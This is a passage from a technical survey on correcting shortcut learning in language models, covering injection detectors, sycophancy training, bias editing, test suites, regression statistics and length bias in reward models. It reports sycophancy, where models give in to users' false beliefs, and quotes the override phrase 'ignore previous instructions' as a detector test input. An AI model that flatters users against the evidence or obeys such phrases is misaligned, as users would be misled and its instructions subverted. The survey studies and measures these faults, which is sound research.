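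For *InjecGuard*, Li and Liu (2024) wrote 339 harmless texts containing trigger words common in attacks. Their detector correctly passed 64.31% of these texts and caught 75.95% of real attacks. A standard method for reducing shortcuts raised the share of harmless texts passed to 86.73% but lowered the share of attacks caught to 65.53%. Testing the correction only on harmless texts would not have revealed the drop in attacks caught.

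Li and Liu avoided the loss by training a new detector from scratch. They first fed the detector every token in its vocabulary separately to find the ones it flagged, then had a language model write 1,000 harmless texts containing them. With these texts added to the training data, the new detector passed more of the harmless test texts (87.32%) and caught more of the attacks (77.39%). Training the existing detector further was much less effective, as it then passed 68.14% of the harmless test texts and caught about 75% of the attacks.

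An assistant should not drop a correct answer because the user doubts it, but it should change a wrong one when the user provides evidence. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) measured the two behaviours separately in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*. When a model answered a question correctly, the user objected without giving a reason, and the researchers counted how often the model gave in. When the model answered incorrectly, they gave it a note with the relevant facts and counted how often it corrected itself.

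They then trained the models further on pairs of better and worse replies. The table gives the changes, in percentage points, for Llama-3.1-8B on a fact-checking dataset.

| Training examples | Gives in to pressure | Corrects itself after a note | Corrects itself when the user states the same facts | Accuracy on single questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting pressure | −32.9 | −53.7 | −48.9 | −7.1 |
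| Accepting evidence | +4.2 | −12.5 | +9.1 | 0.0 |
| Both | −26.4 | +0.9 | +9.7 | +2.6 |

Training the model only to resist pressure made it much less likely to change its answers in general. Across four models and four datasets, this training reduced yielding to pressure in 12 of 16 cases. In nine of those 12, the model also corrected itself less often in at least one of the two evidence tests, though some of these drops were only one or two points. Training on examples of both resisting pressure and accepting correction worked well in the case shown, but failed to improve the two behaviours together in seven of the 16 cases.

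An ordinary accuracy test can miss this damage. When Ma and colleagues trained the smaller Llama-3.2-3B to resist pressure on the same dataset, its accuracy on single questions rose by 2.0 points, but its rate of self-correction fell by 11.9 to 18.1 points. They also found that many of the same attention heads and other units drive both sycophancy and self-correction. Ablating the heads responsible for sycophancy would therefore probably also make a model less responsive to evidence.

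### When removing one shortcut exposes another

A model often has several shortcuts, and removing one can make errors caused by another more frequent. Alavi explains this with a linear classifier for data with one core feature and several shortcut features that are independent once the label is fixed. The strength of a feature, which the paper calls its salience, is

salience = log (probability that the feature points to the right label / probability that it points to the wrong one).

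A developer removes a shortcut by training on edited inputs in which its feature takes random values. The paper calls such a shortcut covered, and real corrections usually cover only some of a model's shortcuts. If the core feature of an input points to the right label, the classifier's margin on that input is

margin = salience of the core + saliences of the uncovered shortcuts that point to the right label − saliences of the uncovered shortcuts that mislead.

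The classifier is right exactly when the margin is positive. Suppose the core feature has a salience of 2 and the two shortcuts have saliences of 1.5 and 2.5, so they point to the right label 88%, 82% and 92% of the time, respectively. The table shows the margins before and after a correction.

| Shortcuts that mislead | No correction | First shortcut removed | Second shortcut removed |
|---|---|---|---|
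| Neither | 6 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| Only the first | 3 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Only the second | 1 | −0.5 | 3.5 |
| Both | −2 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

Before the correction, the classifier correctly classifies inputs where only the second shortcut misleads, because their margin is 2 + 1.5 − 2.5 = 1. Removing the first shortcut lowers the margin to 2 − 2.5 = −0.5, so the classifier now gets them wrong. This happens even though the weight on the second shortcut has not grown, because the first shortcut had been counteracting it in these inputs.

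The worst group's margin still improves, from −2 to −0.5. Alavi proves that covering more shortcuts never lowers worst-group accuracy in this model, though it can lower accuracy in particular groups. In the example, worst-group accuracy is zero both before and after the first shortcut is gone, but overall accuracy on a test with equal numbers of all four groups falls from 75% to 50%. A developer therefore has to check every group, because the worst group's results alone would not show this drop.

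The table also shows that the order of corrections matters. Removing the second, stronger shortcut would have made all four margins positive. In general, the classifier gets every group right once the core's salience exceeds the sum of the remaining shortcuts' saliences. It therefore makes sense to start with the strongest shortcut, and it is unnecessary to remove them all.

Alavi's network experiments on this theory all use images. In the test with cats and dogs, removing a shortcut that pointed to the right label lowered accuracy by 32.7 points on average when another shortcut still pointed to the wrong one. The effect was smaller for bird photographs in which both the background and a watermark were shortcuts. Removing the background shortcut lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark pointed to the wrong label. It also raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5%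 to 93.4%, so most users would accept that trade.

The evidence for text is less systematic but supports the same conclusion. For instance, the mask that Meissner and colleagues trained against word overlap lowered BERT's accuracy on entailment pairs with a negation word. *MiMu* (2025) lists particular words, overlap between two passages, position and style as the main kinds of shortcut that researchers have found in text. A developer who corrects one of them should measure the others before and after the correction.

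Counting changed predictions is a poor way to detect what else a correction has changed when a model has many shortcuts, because the other shortcuts can keep a prediction the same after an edit changes one of them. In a test with eight shortcuts, Alavi found that counting changed predictions detected nothing in three of five runs, while measuring the change in the model's score detected all eight.

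### Edits that change the core content by mistake

Training on counterfactual edits can also weaken the core feature if the edits change more than they should. An edit meant to change the pronouns in a paralegal's biography might also turn "prepared documents for an attorney" into "argued cases in court". If the program that checks the edits accepts it, the model learns to label an attorney's career "paralegal". With enough of these errors, a shortcut that the edits don't cover outweighs the core feature.

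Alavi derives how large a share of wrong edits the linear classifier can tolerate before it fails on some group:

tolerance = (p − σ(R)) / (2p − 1).

Here p is the probability that the core feature points to the right label, R is the sum of the saliences of the shortcuts the correction does not cover, and σ turns log-odds into a probability. In the example above, p is 0.881. If only the shortcut with salience 1.5 remains, the tolerance is (0.881 − 0.818) / 0.762, or about 8%. If no shortcut remains, it is 50%. An incomplete correction therefore has a lower tolerance for wrong edits.

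Experiments on bird photographs confirmed this. With only the background shortcut covered, making 5% of the edits wrong cut worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4%. The formula had predicted a tolerance of 10%, but it assumed that the labels were equally common. Because one label made up only 21% of the images, Alavi lowered the predicted tolerance to 3%, which fits the results much better. Real networks also got worse gradually, rather than at the sharp threshold the linear theory predicts.

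A developer can estimate the share of wrong edits by checking a sample by hand, but a small sample can miss a harmful error rate. If all 50 edits in a sample are correct, the upper limit on the share of wrong edits is still 5.8%, which does not rule out the 5% that badly damaged the bird classifier. Alavi's audit used a sample of that size. To bring the limit below 3%, a developer would have to check about 100 edits and find no errors. Text editors may not be reliable enough to pass that check, since six of the 100 accepted edits that people checked for Ravuru and Srivastava no longer had the right label.

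### Damage to unrelated abilities

Corrections inside a network can affect behaviour unrelated to the shortcut, because the same weights and units serve many purposes. In *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025) tested this with four post-hoc methods on ten language models of one to seven billion weights. One method edits weights, two project out a bias direction while the model runs, and the last adds an instruction to the prompt. They used each method to target stereotypes about gender, race, religion or profession, then measured stereotyping in all four categories.

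They used StereoSet, a test in which each item has a context and three possible continuations: a stereotype, its opposite and an unrelated sentence. The language score is the percentage of items where the model prefers at least one of the two relevant continuations to the unrelated one. The stereotype score S is the percentage where it prefers the stereotype to its opposite, so 50 is ideal. A combined score rewards both:

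combined score = language score × min(S, 100 − S) / 50.

A model with a language score of 90 and a stereotype score of 60 gets a combined score of 90 × 40/50 = 72. If a correction removes the bias by lowering the stereotype score to the ideal 50, but also lowers the language score to 70, the combined score falls to 70, which makes the model slightly worse overall.

The combined score for the targeted kind of stereotype improved significantly in only 20.6% of the 160 experiments. For untargeted kinds, the combined score got significantly worse in 31.5% of the evaluations. Weight editing lowered the targeted stereotype score most often, in 72.5% of its runs, but its results also varied most. One of its largest accidental improvements on an untargeted stereotype came with a drop of more than 20% in the language score. Smaller models generally lost more language ability. The figures for religion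 are less certain because they rest on only 78 items.

Studies disagree about how much editing a model's factual knowledge damages its other abilities. *Latent Knowledge Scalpel* (2025) reports that changing thousands of facts at once with MEMIT or AlphaEdit, two common methods of weight editing, substantially lowered models' scores in mathematics, sentiment analysis and natural language inference. The comparison may not be impartial, because the paper proposes a competing method, with which models kept nearly all of these abilities after 10,000 edits.

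Scores on general tests can stay nearly the same even when an edit has side effects. In *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (2026), edits to Llama-2-7B lowered MMLU accuracy from 45.15% to 44.73% at worst, and the largest drop on any general test was 2.5 points. Yet the same edits changed how often the model gave harmful answers in the form of pseudocode.

Correcting one shortcut probably requires fewer changes than rewriting thousands of facts, so the milder result may be the better guide. Developers still have to test each case, and the usual check for side effects of weight edits is weak. This check, called locality, tests whether an edit leaves unrelated answers unchanged, but *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) points out that it is too narrow to capture all the damage.

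*Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a more thorough procedure for edits that stop a model from reciting memorised text. It tests other contexts that call for the same words, then random texts, then general abilities. For the random texts, it compares the probabilities of every possible next token with

KL = Σ p_before · log (p_before / p_after),

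which is zero if nothing has changed. If a model with two options moves from 90% and 10% to 80% and 20%, the value is 0.037, even though the preferred option is the same. The measure can therefore detect a drift before it causes errors, and it needs no labels.

The procedure also applies 100 edits in a row without restoring the original weights, and repeats the tests after 1, 10, 25, 50 and 100 of them. Developers who correct one shortcut after another could do the same, since damage that is negligible after one edit may add up.

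### Behavioural test suites

General benchmarks consist mostly of typical inputs, so they may contain few that exercise a particular ability. CheckList, which Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Beyond Accuracy*, helps developers write more specific tests. They fill in a grid with abilities as rows, such as handling negation, names or the order of events, and three types of test as columns:

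- A minimum functionality test uses simple inputs with a known answer, such as "The food is not poor", which should not count as negative.
- An invariance test changes something irrelevant, such as a person's name, and checks that the prediction stays the same.
- A directional test makes a change with a known effect. For example, adding "You are lame" to a complaint should not make its predicted sentiment more positive.

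A template such as "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}" generates hundreds of test sentences from three short word lists. A version of BERT with 92.7% accuracy on film reviews failed 84.8% of the tests with sentences such as "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't". In a user study, people who used CheckList, a tool for creating such tests, found almost three times as many faults as people without it.

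The three types of test detect different side effects. Invariance tests on features other than the corrected one can reveal a growing reliance on another shortcut, and they work on unlabelled texts. Murty and colleagues used tests of this kind to confirm that their language patches did not change the model's behaviour on other inputs. Directional tests are better for detecting over-correction, because they check that a model still responds to legitimate evidence. For instance, a detector of prompt injections should rate a harmless request as more likely to be an injection when someone adds "ignore previous instructions" to it. Minimum functionality tests can check abilities that the correction should not have affected.

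A test suite loses much of its value once developers train on it, because a model can learn to pass the tests while getting worse at the task. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2023), in *Cross-functional Analysis of Generalisation in Behavioural Learning*, trained BERT models on ordinary data and then on CheckList suites. The models passed far more of the suites' tests, but accuracy on film reviews fell from 91.74% to 82.34%. On SQuAD, where the model has to find the answer to a question in a passage, the share of exactly correct answers fell from 84.58% to 3.82%.

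Mixing ordinary data into the training mostly prevented this collapse, and the SQuAD score rose slightly to 85.45%. But the improvement on the suite was narrow. The next table gives a combined score for models trained on the mixture, which is the harmonic mean of in-distribution performance and the share of suite tests passed. A behaviour is one line of the suite, such as ignoring changes of name, and an ability is a whole group of behaviours.

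| Task | No training on the suite | All behaviours trained | Tested behaviour left out of training | Tested ability left out of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 72.9 | 94.2 | 91.0 | 80.1 |
| Paraphrases | 74.7 | 94.0 | 77.9 | 72.6 |
| Reading comprehension | 67.6 | 91.4 | 66.5 | 64.4 |

For reading comprehension, training on the test suite raised the model's score by 24 points on behaviours it had practised and lowered it slightly on those it had not. Testing on new sentences did not reveal this difference, because they came from the same templates as the training sentences. A developer who uses some of a suite's tests to make a correction should therefore set aside all the tests for certain abilities and use them only to judge the correction.

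### Comparing predictions input by input

Comparing a model's accuracy before and after a correction shows only the net change in errors. To see how many errors the correction fixed and how many it introduced, a developer can run both versions on the same inputs and compare their answers to each one. Suppose a model is 90% accurate on 10,000 inputs, and a correction fixes 300 errors but introduces 220. Accuracy rises only to 90.8%, although the correction changed whether the answer was right for 520 inputs.

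Researchers use different denominators to calculate the rate of regressions. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) divides by all inputs, which gives a negative flip rate of 2.2% for the 220 regressions here. Sheng and Lu divide by the inputs that the original model got right, here 9,000, which gives 2.4%. These two rates differ more when the original model is less accurate, so a report should state which one it uses. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) divides by the corrected model's errors, here 920, which means that 24% of those errors are mistakes the original model did not make.

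McNemar's test, from 1947, determines whether the net gain could be chance. It uses only the inputs on which one model is right and the other wrong:

(fixed − broken)² / (fixed + broken) = (300 − 220)² / 520 = 12.3.

If the correction were equally likely to fix and to break a prediction, a value above 3.84 would occur about 5% of the time, and one as high as 12.3 less than once in 2,000 times. The gain is therefore very probably real. Treating the two accuracies as coming from separate sets of inputs would give a p-value of about 0.055, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. That calculation does not account for the two models agreeing on most inputs.

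When few predictions change, an exact version of the test is safer. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives an example in which a new method fixes eight of 20 tasks and breaks one. If fixing and breaking were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur in 3.9% of cases.

The test only compares the number of fixes with the number of regressions, so a significant result does not mean that the 220 regressions are acceptable. If a correction fixed 260 inputs and broke another 260, the test statistic would be zero. Repeating the test within groups is more informative. Suppose that 90 of the 220 regressions fall in a group of 500 inputs where the correction fixed only ten errors. Accuracy in this group has dropped by 16 points, even though overall accuracy has risen by 0.8 points. The test for this group gives (10 − 90)² / 100 = 64, which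 is very strong evidence of harm.

Testing many groups increases the risk of a false alarm. To account for this, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, find the task with the strongest evidence of a decline. They then simulate how strong the evidence on the worst task would be if each change were equally likely to be for better or worse. They developed the method for compressed models, but it applies equally to corrected models. One compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B lost only 0.11 points over all tasks combined, a drop that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21). The test of the worst task gave p = 0.014, a sign that the compression had harmed at least one ability.

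Some apparent regressions are noise. Kübler and colleagues ran an unchanged model twice with identical settings, and 1.3% of its answers changed from right to wrong or the reverse. Different hardware or software raised this to as much as 2.8%. Rounding errors cause these changes, because they can alter one token and then everything that follows. On 10,000 inputs, a rate of 1.3% means about 130 changed answers, of which about 65 would look like regressions. Developers should run the original model twice and use the difference as a baseline, especially for models that write long answers.

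Sheng and Lu tried to predict which inputs a model update would break, so that the original model could answer those instead, and found no signal that worked best everywhere. The new model's confidence was most useful for multiple-choice questions and simple mathematics, while comparing the probabilities that the two versions gave to an answer helped more often on harder mathematics and programming. If this method were used after correcting a shortcut, every input returned to the original model would be exposed to the shortcut again.

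### How much a test without failures can rule out

A developer who runs 300 tests for a side effect and finds no failures can conclude, at the usual 95% confidence level, only that the failure rate is below about 1%. If the model failed on 1% of such inputs, the probability of it passing all 300 tests would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%.

As a rule of thumb, n tests without a failure put an upper limit of about 3/n on the failure rate. A limit of 0.1% takes about 3,000 tests, and 0.01% takes about 30,000. Templates can produce that many sentences in seconds, but the calculation assumes that the tests are independent and resemble the inputs the model will receive in use. Three hundred copies of one sentence with different names provide much less evidence than 300 sentences from different users, because a model that handles one copy correctly will probably handle the others too.

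## Whether the corrections carry over to large general-purpose models

Researchers developed most of these corrections for classifiers, which do one task and choose from a fixed set of labels. A general-purpose model such as a chatbot does thousands of tasks and answers in free text, so it lacks much of what these methods rely on.

### What changes in a general model

A general model has no single training set to inspect or rebalance. Song and colleagues trace the shortcuts of large language models to pretraining on general text, later training on instructions, and the examples in the prompt. A user can easily replace a lopsided set of examples in a prompt, but nobody can sort a large part of the web into groups by label and shortcut feature. GPT-4, for instance, decoded at least half of the messages whose letters had been shifted by 1, 3 or 13 places in the alphabet, the most common shifts,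 but less than 3% for any other shift. In the studies that Song and colleagues reviewed, which date from 2024 or earlier, larger models were often more prone to shortcuts, partly because they pick up patterns in a prompt more readily.

Free text also makes a correction harder to apply and to test. If someone swaps the gender in a request for career advice, the two answers will differ in wording anyway, so a person or another model has to judge whether the difference matters. Retraining the last layer no longer targets one task, because in a chatbot that layer is used to predict the next token for every task.

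A feature that is a shortcut in one request can be evidence in another. A user's opinion should not affect how a model grades a proof, but the model needs it to recommend a film. Developers can therefore call a feature irrelevant only to certain requests, but changing the model's weights affects all requests. For example, editing weights to reduce one stereotype often made others worse.

### Three ways of fine-tuning on data with planted shortcuts

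One way to correct a general model is to train it further, and developers have several methods to choose from. Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, a study from the data company Scale AI, compared three of them:

- Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce good answers token by token.
- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of answers to the same prompt and makes the better answer more probable relative to the worse one.
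- Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) needs no pairs, only single answers that someone has marked as good or bad.

The researchers trained Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters on school mathematics, questions about a document, and instructions with constraints such as a word limit. Each of nine datasets had a planted pattern in either 10% or 90% of the examples. Some patterns added an irrelevant feature, such as a date, to the good answers. Others narrowed the data, for instance by using only maths problems with answers from 1 to 5. The table shows accuracy on broader tests, averaged over the three models, first with 10% of the examples affected and then with 90%.

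| Task and pattern in the good answers | Supervised | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths: a particular word | 55.1% → 56.7% | 77.5% → 78.1% | 80.2% → 80.7% |
| Maths: results from 1 to 5 only | 53.8% → 64.3% | 78.7% → 77.9% | 80.0% → 75.1% |
| Documents: a particular word | 46.6% → 46.9% | 30.5% → 30.7% | 31.1% → 30.6% |
| Documents: a date | 39.9% → 42.3% | 31.1% → 30.2% | 30.4% → 31.7% |
| Documents: answer never near the start of the text | 43.9% → 32.0% | 30.5% → 30.1% | 30.2% → 29.0% |
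| Documents: always "no answer" | 46.5% → 10.8% | 30.9% → 28.4% | 30.7% → 20.0% |
| Instructions: a vocabulary of three words | 38.5% → 32.9% | 40.1% → 37.1% | 38.4% → 39.9% |

On the other two instruction datasets, most of the models scored close to zero.

No method was best in every test. DPO and KTO did better in mathematics, while supervised fine-tuning usually did better on documents but collapsed when most of the good answers were "no answer". More planted examples did not always make results worse, and in one maths test supervised fine-tuning improved by more than ten points when there were more of them.

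DPO's scores may have hardly moved because it changed the models less, not because it resists shortcuts. Supervised fine-tuning made three passes through the data, with steps nearly seven times as large as DPO's, while DPO and KTO made only one pass. Scores for the models before training would help to settle this, but Shuieh and colleagues do not report them. The study also measures how models acquire shortcuts, so it is only indirect evidence about how to remove them. Developers can conclude that switching training methods is no substitute for better data.

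### Shortcut and task directions inside small models

Whether a shortcut can be removed cleanly may depend on how the model represents it. Singh (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, trained two linear probes at each layer of a model, one for the task label and one for the shortcut feature. If their weights form the directions w_task and w_shortcut, the measure is

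entanglement = |w_task · w_shortcut| / (length of w_task × length of w_shortcut).

The absolute cosine similarity between the task direction and the shortcut direction is 0 if they are at right angles and 1 if they lie on the same line. For a task direction of (1, 0) and a shortcut direction of (0.6, 0.8), it is 0.6.

Singh studied three shortcuts in Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 1B, small language models with about a billion weights each. Two were planted in film reviews. Either negative reviews were in capitals and positive ones in lower case, or the reviews began with "Speaker 1:" or "Speaker 2:" depending on the label. The third was word overlap in natural language inference. Each shortcut fitted 99% of the training examples. A penalty during training discouraged the model from aligning the two directions. The table gives accuracy on tests where the shortcut did not help. It includes JTT,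 which trains again with more weight on earlier errors, for comparison.

| Shortcut | Model | Ordinary training | Penalty | JTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | Llama | 69.6% | 79.6% | 67.9% |
| Capitals | Gemma | 61.2% | 71.2% | 62.7% |
| Speaker label | Llama | 86.0% | 85.8% | 88.1% |
| Speaker label | Gemma | 88.2% | 88.0% | 88.9% |
| Word overlap | Llama | 80.2% | 90.2% | 81.6% |
| Word overlap | Gemma | 81.3% | 91.3% | 81.6% |

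The penalty helped with capitals and word overlap but not with the speaker label. Singh attributes this to the models representing the speaker label almost at right angles to the task. A probe could detect the label easily, but the entanglement after ordinary training was below 0.01, so there was little for the penalty to correct. JTT had a different problem with capitals. Llama made only 7 errors on 10,000 training examples, so JTT had almost no examples to give more weight to.

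These results need replication. The gain was exactly 10.0 points in all four successful cases and the loss exactly 0.2 points in the other two, which is very unlikely to occur by chance. In separate runs that tracked Llama through training, entanglement was about as low for word overlap as for the speaker label, roughly 0.1 to 0.15. That weakens the claim that entanglement predicts where the penalty will help.

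The penalty acts during the training that creates the shortcut, so this was not post-hoc correction. Both models also had only two possible outputs, so Singh tested general models as classifiers.

### How a regression removes the effect of length

The best-studied correction for large models concerns those that grade other models' answers. A reward model gives each answer a score meant to predict human approval, and developers use the scores to train chatbots. A model judge is a language model that compares two answers. Both tend to favour long answers, so a chatbot trained on their output learns to be wordy.

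Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, assume that a reward model's score is the sum of the answer's true quality and a bonus that depends only on its length. To estimate the bonus, they take many answers with their scores and fit a straight line to those of similar length, with more weight on the closest ones. They repeat this for every length, with less weight on outliers each time. The corrected score is

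corrected score = original score − score that the regression predicts from length.

Suppose a 2,000-character answer scores 4.0 and an 800-character answer scores 3.5. If the regression predicts 3.2 for the longer answer and 2.1 for the shorter one, the corrected scores are 0.8 and 1.4, so the shorter answer ranks higher.

The regression method needs no labels and no access to the weights, and it corrected 300,000 scores in 30 seconds on one processor. Huang and colleagues tested it on 33 reward models with RewardBench, a collection of prompts that each have a better and a worse answer. The average strength of the correlation between answer length and score fell from 0.29 to 0.02. Accuracy fell for five models, by at most about one point. Combining the regression with a fixed penalty per character raised the average benchmark score by 3.11 points.

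Changing how the reward model learns had a smaller effect in another test. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports that its training method lowered the correlation only from 0.533 to 0.468, although this was the lowest correlation among the methods it compared.

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, use a similar idea for model judges. In AlpacaEval, a judge based on GPT-4 compares a chatbot's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model, and the chatbot's win rate is its average probability of winning. They fit the formula

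log-odds of winning = model term + φ · tanh(length difference / its standard deviation) + instruction term.

The tanh function levels off, so extra length brings smaller and smaller gains, and φ measures how much the judge rewards length. Setting the length term to zero estimates the result for answers of equal length. If the model term is 0.2, the length term 0.8 and the instruction term 0, this lowers the probability of winning from 73% to 55%.

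Before the correction, asking GPT-4 Turbo for detailed instead of concise answers raised its win rate from 22.9% to 64.3%. Afterwards, the range was 41.9% to 51.6%. The correction also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on pairs of anonymous answers, from 0.94 to 0.98. With 38 models, this improvement was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07).

### What the regression removes when length is deserved

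Both methods treat the whole effect of length as a fault. Huang and colleagues openly assume that true quality is, on average, the same at every length. In the example above, the regression subtracted 1.1 points from the longer answer's lead. If 0.7 of those points reflected better content, it should have subtracted only 0.4, and the longer answer would still have won by 0.1.

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, argue that longer answers often win because they contain more information. They had GPT-4 answer the AlpacaEval instructions in different ways and asked people to compare these answers with its ordinary ones. The table shows win rates.

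| Instruction to GPT-4 | People | Judge | Judge with length correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% |
| Be detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% |
| Be detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% |

The correction moved the judge's verdicts further from people's every time. This is consistent with the better match with Chatbot Arena, because a correction can improve a ranking of different models while misestimating what one model gains by writing more. People may also favour length for its own sake, so agreeing with them does not prove that a judgement is fair.

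Hu and colleagues prefer to compare each answer with a reference answer of similar length, which brought the judge's results within about one point of people's on average. The regression can also fail if a model's answers vary too little in length. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that the regression needs both short and long answers from a model to estimate the effect of length, and that AlpacaEval does not check for this.

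Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, measured the trade-off between easy and hard pairs in RM-Bench. In easy pairs the correct answer is more elaborate, and in hard pairs the wrong answer is more elaborate. They also tried a correction that finds units inside the network whose activity rises or falls with length, paragraphs, bold text, exclamation marks or overlap with the question, and holds those units at their median values. The table gives accuracy for two reward models. The overall figure also includes pairs of similar style.

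| Reward model and correction | Easy pairs | Hard pairs | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX, none | 88.4% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
| FsfairX, length regression | 59.6% | 80.1% | 71.3% |
| FsfairX, fixed units | 89.0% | 49.0% | 71.2% |
| GRM, none | 86.7% | 45.7% | 68.0% |
| GRM, length regression | 69.5% | 67.0% | 68.9% |
| GRM, fixed units | 86.2% | 47.6% | 68.6% |

A reward model that ignored style should be about equally accurate on easy and hard pairs. The regression nearly achieved this for GRM, but it made FsfairX prefer plain answers, which is the opposite shortcut. Overall accuracy hardly changed in either case, so the regression mostly replaced one set of errors with another. Fixing the units avoided the losses on easy pairs but corrected very little on hard ones.

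### Removing a direction from a reward model

Developers of newer reward models have tried to train out the preference for length, and have sometimes overcorrected. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) had five reward models compare a wrong answer to a school maths problem with a correct answer of either about 170 or about 480 words. An older model favoured the long correct answers, while several of the newer ones gave them lower scores and more often preferred the wrong answer.

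The correction subtracts the average representation of the short correct answers from that of the long ones, and projects the resulting direction out of the last layer. This removes the length signal whichever way the model uses it, so the gap narrowed for both kinds of fault. The same method reduced a bias against answers that begin with "I'm not entirely sure" and, in some of the models, a preference for certain answer positions. Applying all three corrections together lowered average accuracy on the RewardBench 2 benchmark from 70.1% to 69.3%.

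Reward models are often used to pick the best of many answers to one question. When Fein and colleagues tested this with 64 answers per maths problem, removing the length direction cut the average correlation between length and score from 0.076 to 0.007, but accuracy rose only from 62.1% to 62.8%. On open-ended prompts, the method did better than the regression of Huang and colleagues, which estimates the effect of length from all prompts together and so can be wrong for a particular prompt.

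### Instructions and steering against sycophancy

Sycophancy is harder to correct than a preference for length because a user's view is often worth considering, and models do not seem to judge well when it is. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) reports that a bare opinion from the user led models to agree with false beliefs 63.7% of the time on average. Whether the user claimed to be a beginner or an expert changed this rate by at most 4.4 percentage points in any model.

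The simplest correction is to tell the model to avoid the behaviour. *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) tested this for sycophancy by adding remarks such as "It is probably not the case" to questions and instructing models not to be sycophantic or let the premise influence their answers. The instruction left sycophancy largely unchanged in most models and made it worse in some. Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus responded best, but they still leaned towards the user's premise.

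*Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) had models judge between two parties, one of whom was the user. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, sided overwhelmingly with the user under every instruction. GPT-4.1 improved somewhat under most of them, but "don't be sycophantic" turned it against the user, with a bias of −5.94 in log-odds, or a factor of about 380 in the odds. A developer who checked only whether the model still favoured the user would have counted this as a success.

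Hiding the opinion from the model works better than asking the model to ignore it, at least where a program can find the opinion. Averaging over edited opinions, as Matton and colleagues did, greatly improved maths grading, even in models that had not been trained on the task.

Steering changes a model's internal activity instead of its prompt, usually by adding or removing a direction. Fein and colleagues tried removing a direction for agreement with the user from their five reward models, using only questions that each model got right without a hint. The models preferred a wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases when the user suggested it, and the right answer in 60% to nearly 100% of cases when the user suggested that. Removing the direction could not reduce the harmful agreement without also reducing the helpful kind or causing other losses. This is consistent with Ma and colleagues' finding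 that sycophancy and self-correction share many attention heads.

Smaller changes have not clearly solved the problem. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) describes a correction limited to a few internal units of Gemma-2, in versions with two and nine billion weights. A variant based on probes did better on four sycophancy tests in the larger model but worse in the smaller one.

### Which methods have evidence at this scale

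The evidence is strongest where a general model acts like a classifier, by giving a score or choosing from a list.

| Method | Evidence in general models | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution penalties | None for free text; the tests used small classifiers. | A long answer has no single prediction whose attribution a penalty could lower. |
| Plain instructions | Tests on several models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude, found weak or inconsistent effects. | The same wording can help one model and reverse the bias of another. |
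| Averaging over edits or answer orders | Good results for grading and multiple-choice questions. | Nobody can average two essays. |
| Regression on length | Good results for reducing length bias in reward models and judges. | It also removes length that an answer deserves. |
| Retraining the last layer on balanced groups | None for chatbots; the text results are for BERT. | The layer serves every task. |
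| Further training on better and worse answers | Mixed results against sycophancy in small open models. | The model may also become less responsive to evidence. |
| Removing internal directions or units | Good results for length and expressed uncertainty in reward models, mixed for sycophancy. | The shortcut may share its direction with useful evidence. |

Correcting the reward model can change free text indirectly. Huang and colleagues used their corrected scores to choose better and worse answers for DPO. Compared with training on the original scores, this raised the length-controlled win rate by about 9.5 points for chatbots based on Llama-3-8B and about 7 for those based on Gemma-2-9B. Like the scores, that win rate is corrected for length, so it may overstate the improvement. Shinoda and colleagues, who fixed units in GRM, provide a partial check because they also report win rates without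 the length correction. For Llama, the ordinary win rate rose from 47.5% to 50.1% and the length-controlled one from 37.5% to 41.9%. For Gemma, the ordinary rate fell by 0.6 points and the length-controlled one rose by 0.4.
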